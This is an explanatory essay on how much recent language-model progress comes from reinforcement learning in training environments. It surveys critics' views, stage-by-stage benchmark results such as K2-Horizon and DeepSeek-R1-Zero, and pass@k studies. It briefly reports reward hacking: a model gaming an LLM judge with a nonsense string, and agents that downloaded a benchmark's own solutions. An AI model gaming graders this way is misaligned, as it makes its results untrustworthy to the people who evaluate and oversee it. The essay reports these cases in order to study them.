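Patel's view of environments has also changed. In December he wrote that if a human-like learner was close, training on checkable results was "doomed". In June he described it as the stage that makes an agent competent enough to start gaining real experience. He imagines an agent at the end of 2027 that works beside someone for a week, gets a thumbs up, and has what it learned added to the base model. By then, most improvement would come after a model's release. On this view, environments are still temporary, but necessary.

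### Work that nobody can replay

The June essay also gives a reason why models might run out of useful things to learn from environments. Models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming, although it is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax return was filed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel attributed part of the gap to what he calls grindability. A thousand agents can attempt the same change to a code repository at once, but they can't all attempt the same checkout on Amazon, which is why imitation sites are needed.

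Patel expects models to become good enough at programming to build such copies themselves. But attempts to start a business, win a court case or get a candidate elected happen in the real world, and the result may take years. Nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to find out whether the speech mattered. Learning from so few attempts would require a method that needs far less data.

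Reed adds that the internet contains plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. Programming is the exception, because the code is the work. He compares current training for other jobs to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Some of the missing information does not exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will choose until a company offers them the product, so even a very good simulator could not supply the answer.

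Richard Sutton goes further and objects to language models even as the starting point, as he said in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In an essay with David Silver, he had already called for agents that learn from the consequences of their actions in the real world. Patel disagreed, comparing human text to fossil fuels on the Dwarkesh Podcast and saying that a civilisation is not on a dead-end track just because it uses a fuel that will run out. He still thinks the eventual successors to language models will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

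Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a model trained in a simulator will always meet something new and must be able to learn from it. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. An expert would have to work out what its training data should contain before anyone could generate it.

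The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that several of the newest self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and get good results. Javed asked how many engineers had built those simulators, and how often they had to correct them after the cars drove on real roads. He wants agents to learn in simulators, as long as they build these from their own experience and can correct them. So he objects to purpose-built environments mainly because they depend on people. That dependence may be acceptable for a task as valuable as driving.

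The two founders also seem more relaxed about language models than Sutton's earlier objection suggests. Sequoia Capital quotes Javed as saying that developers can pretrain as much as they like, and that the big disagreement is over what happens next, when the model goes into use and stops learning. Sutton says that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". He may have changed his emphasis more than his position, since he still thinks a system whose weights never change cannot have real expertise.

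### Karpathy's quarrel with the learning rule

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, likes environments but distrusts the way models learn in them. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he wants developers to build a large, varied and high-quality set of environments, much as they once collected text, and he expects reinforcement learning to keep growing substantially. His doubts are about the longer term, because he thinks people learn intellectual skills in more powerful and efficient ways, which nobody has yet properly invented and scaled up for machines.

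In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible" but said everything before it was much worse, because models could only imitate people. He objected that a single score reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt along with the useful steps, whereas a person would review which parts went well.

Scoring each step separately would help, but someone has to supply the scores. Laboratories try to use other language models as judges, and Karpathy described how this can fail. In one training run, the model being trained suddenly began to earn perfect marks in mathematics. Its answers started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge happened to rate as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the next version will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thinks the field needs perhaps three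 to five more major advances in its algorithms.

At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before language models were capable of it. The agent succeeded too rarely to learn anything. Developers now train similar agents successfully because they start with a pretrained language model. An approach that fails can therefore work later, once another part of the system has improved, and the same could happen with the methods Karpathy now finds inadequate.

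Karpathy changed his mind about agents. In October 2025 he had said that they did not yet work and that fixing them would take about a decade. By early 2026 he thought that coding agents had become reliable since December, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. If training in environments produced much of that improvement, reinforcement learning has turned out to be more useful than he expected. He credited better models and their ability to stay on a task for longer, which doesn't establish what kind of training made them better. In May he joined Anthropic to work on pretraining. *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026) reports that his team will use Claude, the company's model, to speed up pretraining research. Neither his new view of agents nor his new job means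 that he has retracted what he said about reinforcement learning.

### Narrow tests and paid experts

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, is more concerned with the choice of tasks. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that training aimed at evaluations produces narrow competence. If so, a laboratory that models its environments on well-known benchmarks would see its scores rise faster than its models' usefulness. This is a criticism of how laboratories choose environments, and they could respond by making the environments more varied. It is an argument against environments themselves only if training on varied ones also fails to carry over to new work.

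Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, wrote in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a new benchmark record depends on billions of dollars paid to doctors, scientists and other experts for questions and worked answers aimed at exactly the abilities the benchmark tests. He compared this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which people had to write out specialists' knowledge by hand. The need for so much effort moved him slightly towards expecting human-level AI later, because it suggested that models still lack the core of learning.

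Millidge does not show how much improvement the spending on data bought. The spending also covers data of all kinds, including example answers that have nothing to do with environments. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, gives some experimental support for the general idea. But it was a small-scale study of pretraining, where the data improved through wider collection and better filtering of public text, and it did not test the value of tasks written by paid experts.

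In September 2026, Millidge sounded more confident about generalisation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, several researchers were asked what technical obstacle would be to blame if superintelligence had not arrived by 2036. Millidge answers that models might become extremely good at everything people put into an environment but still face a stubborn gap between simulation and reality. He considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. He could still be right that developers paid heavily for the progress so far, since the same expensive data might teach skills that carry over.

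### The questions on which the camps part

Few of the critics deny that training in environments works today. Their disagreement with its advocates comes down to six factual questions:

1. **How much recent progress came from environments?** Greenblatt credits better environments with a substantial part of it. Millidge's argument is about paid data in general, so separating environments from other data, pretraining and inference compute matters to both.
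2. **Does reinforcement learning give a model new abilities?** Karpathy thinks it can discover solutions that no person would have found. If it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, further gains will depend on a better base model.
3. **How far do skills carry over?** Barnett and colleagues expect thousands of varied environments to produce a general learner, while Patel and Reed see laboratories adding skills one at a time. It would help to know whether models trained in more environments pick up an unfamiliar task faster, without further training.
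4. **What does more computation buy?** Patel notes that pretraining followed a clear public trend over many orders of magnitude and that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has no equally well-established one.
5. **Can models build and grade environments without much human help?** Cheap, reliable environments would weaken both the macrophage example and Javed's complaint about engineers. Judges that reward nonsense would strengthen the critics' case.
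6. **Can models learn enough from real work, and how soon?** The answer has to cover small amounts of experience from a single workplace as well as data pooled from millions of users, because the biologist's laboratory has only its own slides to offer.

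## How much of recent progress came from training in environments

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a laboratory would need to test the same model just before and just after it. Both tests would need the same tools and the same limit on thinking tokens, since better tools or longer thinking can raise a score without any training. Training a third copy on the same tasks by imitation would also help show whether reinforcement learning added anything that copying good examples could not. None of the published results below meets all of these conditions, but some come close enough to be useful.

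### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, gave an early before-and-after result. The team trained DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. The model worked on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A rule-based grader scored its responses, giving equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were inside the required tags.

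*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the model's most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, probably from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.

No other training came between the two measurements, so the gain came from reinforcement learning. But thinking length also changed a great deal. Answers grew longer throughout training, and accuracy and length both jumped when the team doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. The model may also have gained some points by learning to format its answers as expected.

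R1-Zero is weak evidence about training in simulated workplaces, because its environment was little more than an answer checker. But it did show that reinforcement learning can produce a large gain cheaply. By the cost figures given earlier, reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 together cost about a twentieth as much as pretraining.

### One model measured stage by stage

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a much more detailed record. It covers six open models. The team pretrained the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on about 1.9 trillion. It then trained five copies of that model by reinforcement learning, each in a different area: web search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included admitting ignorance).

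Next, the team merged the five copies into a single model by combining their weight changes. Finally, it used supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens to address weaknesses found in tests of the merged model. The table shows the scores at each point, and its last column gives the share of the total gain achieved by the end of merging.

| Benchmark | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning and merging | After supervised fine-tuning | Share of gain from reinforcement learning and merging |
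|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a live command-line session) | 37.8 | 46.1 | 70.2 | 26% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 11.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 | 37% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 15.9 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 25% |
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 59.2 | 68.1 | 72.8 | 65% |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 15.1 | 34.9 | 74.7 | 33% |

On four of the five benchmarks, imitation at the end added more than reinforcement learning did. Web research was the exception, though some of the gain there came from merging. The search copy scored 62.5 on BrowseComp by itself, and merging it with the other four copies raised the score to 68.1.

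The knowledge-work copy was trained in the setting most like the simulated offices at the centre of the dispute. Its training consisted of 5,600 tasks in an isolated workspace, where it wrote and ran code to produce files that a judging model graded. It scored about 59 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, up from 45 before reinforcement learning.

In the training records, the average task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. The score that training maximised, which subtracted penalties for faulty tool calls, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. About half of this larger rise came from avoiding penalties. At the start, 32.2% of attempts contained an invalid tool call, and nearly all of these errors disappeared within 30 updates.

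The search copy's progress is less certain. Its average training score rose from 55.4% to 61.8% excluding attempts that ran past the length limit, but only from 47.6% to 47.9% counting those attempts as failures.

Much of the final gain on Terminal-Bench seems to come from learning to work with Terminus-2, the program the test uses to give the model a terminal session. The session stays open, so a command can hang and the model has to decide what to do. Neither mid-training nor reinforcement learning had included Terminus-2 examples. After mid-training, the model tried to interrupt or kill something for at least five turns in a row in 12.9% of attempts. Reinforcement learning barely changed this, at 11.6%. In the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged output. After the model trained on these examples, fewer than 1% of its attempts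 contained such a loop.

The order of the stages affects these shares. If imitation and reinforcement learning can both fix the same weakness, whichever comes first gets the credit. Here reinforcement learning came first and still produced the smaller gain on most benchmarks. But the team chose the material for the last stage after seeing where the model did badly, an advantage the earlier stage didn't have.

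### Other open-weight models

Most technical reports leave much more doubt about how much environments contributed. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes reinforcement learning in more than 10,000 software-engineering environments, along with terminal and search tasks. GLM-5 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, up from 42 for GLM-4.7. But Zhipu had also increased the model's total size from GLM-4.5's 355 billion parameters to 744 billion, and extended pretraining and mid-training to 28.5 trillion tokens. The index alone doesn't show how much each change contributed to the eight-point gain.

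GLM-5's training stages also overlap. Its developers built environments to produce good examples for supervised fine-tuning, and used models trained by reinforcement learning to improve those examples. A score taken before reinforcement learning would therefore already include some benefit from environments. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the developers distilled from earlier checkpoints to restore skills that the later rounds had damaged.

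Xiaomi's results look more dramatic. According to TuttoAndroid's *Xiaomi apre a tutti MiMo-V2.6* (2026), MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 26 on the same firm's index and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46. The reinforcement learning took 30 updates, about 750,000 rollouts and less than six days, at a stated cost of $2.62 million. The number of rollouts is consistent with the batch size reported in *MiMo-V2.6*.

At the average rollout lengths given earlier, that is about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 0.3% of the number used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share of the computation is higher, because the model has to generate these tokens before it can train on them. The earlier mid-training and supervised fine-tuning may also have contributed to the 20-point jump, and the two index scores do not show what each stage added. If reinforcement learning produced the whole jump, that would be a very large gain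 from relatively little training.

The newsletter ChinaTalk interprets the MiMo-V2.6 results as showing that supervised fine-tuning helped more than reinforcement learning. It cites Mistral Large 4 as an example of the opposite, and suggests that Chinese laboratories may gain more from fine-tuning because they copy stronger models more often. Supervised fine-tuning may also help more because it is the first stage after mid-training and so makes the easy improvements, such as learning the format of a tool call.

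*Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents an open training recipe, gives another example of how far imitation can go. Before any reinforcement learning, its model beat the public version of GLM-4.5-Air, which had been through reinforcement learning, by 24.2 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions. It also led by 6.6 and 3.5 points on two years of AIME math problems, but trailed by 5.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper does not track one set of benchmarks through every training stage, and it warns against crediting a change in score to any single stage.

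Index scores are also hard to compare over time because the scoring method has changed. GLM-5 led the open models in February 2026 with 50 points. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro took the lead in September with 46 under a newer method. Its lower score does not necessarily mean it was the weaker model.

### Claims about closed models

The leading American laboratories publish less, so outsiders have tried to work out what changed between their models. SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. It attributed all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months to post-training (everything after pretraining and mid-training) and larger amounts of RL compute. If so, these models provide something close to the clean comparison, because their base model stayed the same.

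In November 2026, ChinaTalk claimed more broadly that improvements within a model generation come entirely from post-training, citing the steps from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 as examples.

Neither article quotes the laboratories in support of these points. In its public account of o1, OpenAI confirms that more reinforcement learning improved that model, but does not say which base models it used for later ones or how much each training stage contributed.

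SemiAnalysis also explains that OpenAI updates a model's knowledge by mid-training the existing base, and estimates that the company uses 5 to 10 trillion tokens for this. That weakens SemiAnalysis's own conclusion, because two models can share an original base and still differ by a third to two-thirds of the 15.1 trillion tokens that the K2 Team used to pretrain its largest model from scratch. Some of the mid-training material consists of saved rollouts from environments, but much of it may be ordinary text and code.

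Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so even if it accounted for the whole difference between two versions of a model, reinforcement learning might explain only part of that difference. In the K2 model, supervised fine-tuning produced the larger part of the gain on most benchmarks. ChinaTalk itself considers it unclear which of the two methods matters more.

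The pattern also varies between companies. SemiAnalysis credits Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with large gains from pretraining. It estimates that Google used less than 5% as much computation to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it, and that Alibaba's Qwen team was using around 5%. These percentages are a poor guide to how much each stage contributed, because a stage can use little computation and still matter a great deal.

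Effort has moved towards reinforcement learning. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a Scale AI executive said it made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. But Scale sells this work, and demand for it is better evidence of what laboratories hope to gain than of what they have gained.

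Epoch AI has found that its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose faster after April 2024 than before. That date is close to the release of o1, the first reasoning model. But OpenAI trained o1 differently from earlier models and also had it think longer before answering, so the timing does not show how much each change contributed. The timing is also little evidence that training in simulated offices helped, because the early reasoning models practised mainly on mathematics and code.

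### Larger base models

Larger base models could explain some of the progress credited to environments. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, has relied heavily on size. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that post-training of open models has improved quickly while their size has stayed at around one trillion parameters. It expects models of similar size to perform more alike as post-training improves, and to fall further behind the best closed models.

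*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Its developers say that changes to the architecture, data and training recipe made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in Kimi K2. These gains came from outside reinforcement learning, but the team also invested in reinforcement learning and created 51.2 million isolated workspaces during training and evaluation.

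Model size did not determine the ranking on the Artificial Analysis index. TuttoAndroid reports a score of 44 for Kimi K3, two points below Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active. However, Xiaomi released its model about two months later and may have benefited from newer methods of every kind.

The smaller K2 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, allow a better comparison. The team pretrained both on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Only the 7-billion-parameter model then went through reinforcement learning, and both finished with supervised fine-tuning. On Terminal-Bench, the larger model scored 62.6 and the smaller one 44.6, so reinforcement learning did not come close to making up for the difference in size. On τ³-Banking, the smaller model scored slightly higher, 25.8 to 24.1.

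The test settings differed, and the team adapted its recipe for small models. Still, *K2-Horizon* shows that a model can do well as an agent without any reinforcement learning of its own, and that the value of such training depends on the skill. The same caution applies to closed models. If Claude Mythos Preview has a larger base model than its predecessors, some of its longer time horizon came from pretraining.

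### Longer reasoning

Models trained by reinforcement learning usually write more before they answer. During training, the K2 copy that specialised in tool use went from an average of 10,700 tokens per attempt to 18,300, and the knowledge-work copy went from 27,100 to 35,900. Some of their improvement may therefore come from extra inference compute. The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to estimate that share for other models.

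Generating more tokens does not help a model that repeats itself when stuck. On Terminal-Bench, the mid-trained K2 model repeated whole blocks of reasoning word for word in 57 attempts, in one case 76 times in a row. Reinforcement learning removed this tendency. The finished model passed almost twice as many attempts as the mid-trained one and needed an average of 24.9 turns instead of 43.6.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, so giving the untrained model more attempts doesn't seem to close the gap either. Longer reasoning is thus partly a competing explanation for the higher scores and partly how training produces them. R1-Zero is an example of both, since it learned to think for longer and then improved further when the team raised the limit on how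 long it could think.

### Tools, teachers and targeted data

Developers also improve the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The K2 results show how much the fit between model and harness can matter. The Terminus-2 harness rejects any response it cannot read as a correctly formatted list of commands. It rejected 1.49 responses per attempt after mid-training, 3.26 after reinforcement learning in other formats, and 0.11 with the finished model. The Terminal-Bench score rose by 8.3 points during reinforcement learning despite the extra rejections, so formatting problems may have hidden some of what the model had learned. Some of the later 24.1-point gain also came from learning the format, and that part might not carry over to a different harness.

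Distillation is a more serious rival explanation for recent progress, at least for developers behind the leaders. The K2 Team generated its final training examples mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had learned from nine teacher models, which Moonshot AI trained in-house by reinforcement learning in three domains at three levels of reasoning effort. A developer that imitates Kimi K3 gets some of the benefit of that training without running the environments itself. In the K2 results, this benefit appears as a gain from supervised fine-tuning.

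Training data aimed at benchmarks could make any stage seem to contribute more than it did. The K2 Team tested its merged model extensively before choosing what to include in the last stage, so gains on those benchmarks probably overstate the gain on other work. This is less of a concern for the improvement on Terminal-Bench during reinforcement learning, because that stage contained no related tasks.

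New benchmarks offer a partial check, since nobody has had time to train for them. The K2 Team built one from 200 mathematics preprints with known errors. Kimi K3 found 48.8% of the errors, GLM-5.3 51.5% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro 36.8%, but MiMo was two points ahead of both on the Artificial Analysis index. One explanation is that Xiaomi's training prepared MiMo better for the index than for checking proofs. However, this is one unusual task, and the scoring did not penalise false alarms, which favoured models that reported more errors.

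Benchmark scores can also include successes achieved through shortcuts. The team had another model review the 500 successful Terminal-Bench attempts behind the 70.2% score, and it classed 24 as reward hacking. In some of these, the agent had downloaded the benchmark's own solutions. Counting all 24 as failures would lower the score to 66.9%, and most of the improvement would remain.

### How much credit environments can take

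The answer depends on what counts as training in environments. The narrowest definition includes only the weight updates made during reinforcement learning. On the five benchmarks in the table, these updates and the merging that followed produced between a quarter and two-thirds of the K2 model's gain after mid-training. This is fairly good evidence for one model, but the share could easily differ in a laboratory that spends more on reinforcement learning or has no stronger model to imitate.

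A wider count would also include examples that models produced in environments and developers later used for mid-training or supervised fine-tuning. The K2 Team put records of agents at work into its mid-training from the first stage, so even the "before" scores in the table were measured after training on some of this material. On this count, environments could plausibly account for most of the recent improvement in agents' work, but no published experiment has tested this by removing all such data and training the model again.

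The evidence supports Greenblatt's view that environments produced a substantial part of recent progress. It doesn't show that they contributed more than pretraining or better data, especially in closed models, where outsiders can't confirm which versions share a base model.

How important environments seem also depends on a developer's position. One that trails the leaders can get much of the benefit by imitating stronger models, as the K2 Team did, so its own environments will seem less important than environments were to the field as a whole. The laboratory with the strongest model has no better model to imitate, so it has to discover new behaviour, and its main method for this is reinforcement learning in environments.

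## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that a base model lacks. Some hold that it only makes a model give more often the good answers it could already give occasionally. If so, the base model would limit what the training could achieve, and environments would stop being useful once those occasional successes became reliable.

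Even if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, environments would still be useful for making those abilities reliable. They could turn a model that files a tax return correctly once in fifty attempts, too rarely to be useful, into one that does it nearly every time and could be sold. Each new base model would also succeed occasionally at new tasks, which training could then make reliable. But if environments could never add abilities the base model lacked, it would be hard to defend the strongest claim for them, that they will remain the largest source of improvement.

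### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test compares models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over a benchmark. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, the measure shows how many tasks a model can solve at all.

A base model that succeeds 2% of the time on every task has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. A trained model that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 80% at every k. The trained model is 40 times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 80 attempts.

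In practice, researchers run n attempts at each task, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures.

The base model is more useful to someone with a reliable grader, who could run it 128 times and keep an attempt that worked. Without a grader, the user has to rely on a single answer, so the trained model is the better choice.

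### How base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics comparisons used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For most of the trained versions, the reinforcement learning used the GRPO algorithm and problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). The team tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and made similar comparisons for programming and for problems with images.

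The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts per problem grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

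A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so the team read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems from another mathematics collection, Omni-MATH, and followed its scores.

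| Updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the model becomes more accurate while the range of problems it can solve narrows. Overfitting may explain part of the narrowing. Each update used 128 problems, so 450 updates made almost 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. After update 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones. When the team compared six training algorithms, pass@256 on new problems ended between 67.0 and 69.7, close to where it began. They present stronger evidence that the range does not grow than that it narrows.

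They explain the ceiling by how a language model explores. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and kept improving, but a language model has to start from what pretraining taught it, because there are so many possible texts that random writing would almost never earn a reward. Its attempts stay close to what it learned in pretraining, and most that stray far are nonsense, which the training then discourages.

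By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model along the whole curve. The distilled model may have copied some reasoning that R1 learned through reinforcement learning, unless R1's much larger base model could already reason that way.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most likely next token, and right afterwards. When the base model instead chose tokens with some randomness, it solved about a quarter of the problems on one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts.

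Results like these come from tasks on which the base model was already strong. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 96% of the MATH-500 benchmark within 256 attempts, so training had almost no room to extend its range. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning on artificial tasks instead. They argue in a blog post on the same work that the pessimistic reading of pass@k holds only where the base model already scores decently.

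### Training for longer

Another possible explanation is that the runs were too short. NVIDIA developed ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, to test whether a model can get past the usual plateau. *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps across five domains. Both pass@1 and pass@k kept improving, and the model's wording overlapped less with its pretraining data.

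Part of ProRL's recipe is meant to stop the model from settling too early. Like *DAPO*, it filters out tasks where the model's attempts all succeed or all fail. It also allows larger increases in the probability of rare tokens. Like many methods, ProRL penalises the model for drifting from a saved reference copy, but it periodically replaces that copy with a newer one so that the model can move further.

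NVIDIA trained for many more steps than Yue and colleagues did, but it also tested on different tasks. Its evaluation included Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, and a small base model has probably had less practice at those than at school mathematics. The gains in pass@k could therefore come from the choice of tasks as much as from the extra steps.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* provides some separate evidence that training for longer can help. When training resumed from an apparent plateau for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under a scoring rule that was lenient about format. The gain is real, but it does not show that the model solved any problem its base model never could.

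### Models with a known education

Outsiders don't know exactly what data a commercial base model was trained on, so a skill that seems to come from reinforcement learning may already have been learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models (100 million parameters) entirely on generated word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. (This Yue is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.) The researchers then applied GRPO with problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was also correct.

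On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches the result on ordinary benchmarks. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, did raise pass@128. Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence. This training also helped on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, and the largest gain was 42%. Training on problems far outside the pretraining range brought no such gain.

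They also varied the setting of the stories while keeping the arithmetic the same, such as moving from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When simple examples in the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could not make the model good at problems in that setting. When they made up 1%, it could, including on the hardest problems.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to combine skills. They first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of text. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, applying f and then g turns "abc" into "cba" and then "ccbbaa". Reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's use of those functions, but it still couldn't chain them. After reinforcement learning on simple chains, it could handle combinations it had never seen, including chains longer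 than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data produced none of this generalization. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) repeats the task with 24 of the functions and also finds that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning substantially improves accuracy on chains of different lengths.

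*OMEGA* (2025) seems to contradict this. Its models often scored above 69% on two mathematical skills separately but mostly failed on problems that needed both. However, *OMEGA* deliberately left such problems out of training, and Yuan and colleagues' models also failed to combine skills they had practised only separately. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results on programming tasks in which the model writes small simulators, with success on combined tasks near zero before reinforcement learning and higher afterwards. The paper attributes the difference from *OMEGA* to what is being combined, arguing that joining two pieces of code is easier than inventing a new line of reasoning.

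Both papers also tested problems that require a different method from any in training, and there success stayed near zero.

### What counts as new

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) most clearly shows how training can help a great deal without adding new abilities. The study used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and an unfamiliar arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for numbers. The model had to find either the result of a series of operations or, given the result, the starting number.

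The team taught one copy of the model to work forwards from the start, another to work backwards from the result, and a third to use both methods at random. After supervised fine-tuning, all three scored about 80%. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, because each model's only method worked poorly on half the problems. The model taught both methods reached at least 95% by learning which one suited each problem.

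Neither single-method model discovered the other method, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method in any run. The known methods did become more accurate on longer problems, and they treat chaining more steps together as a case of this improvement. Yuan and colleagues call the same sort of change a new skill, so part of the dispute is about words. A person who can add and multiply but cannot yet work out compound interest would learn something by practising it, even though they already knew every operation.

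### Gains from random scores

Some apparent learning depends little on the grader. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the correct scores with worse ones. The table gives the gain on MATH-500 over the original model.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
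| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards decided by a coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more, even when the rewards were meaningless.

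The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on each update, which lets a token's probability rise by at most a fifth of its current value. This restrains rare tokens but not common ones, since a token at 90% would have to pass 108% to reach the limit. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the uneven limit can favour whatever the model already tends to do.

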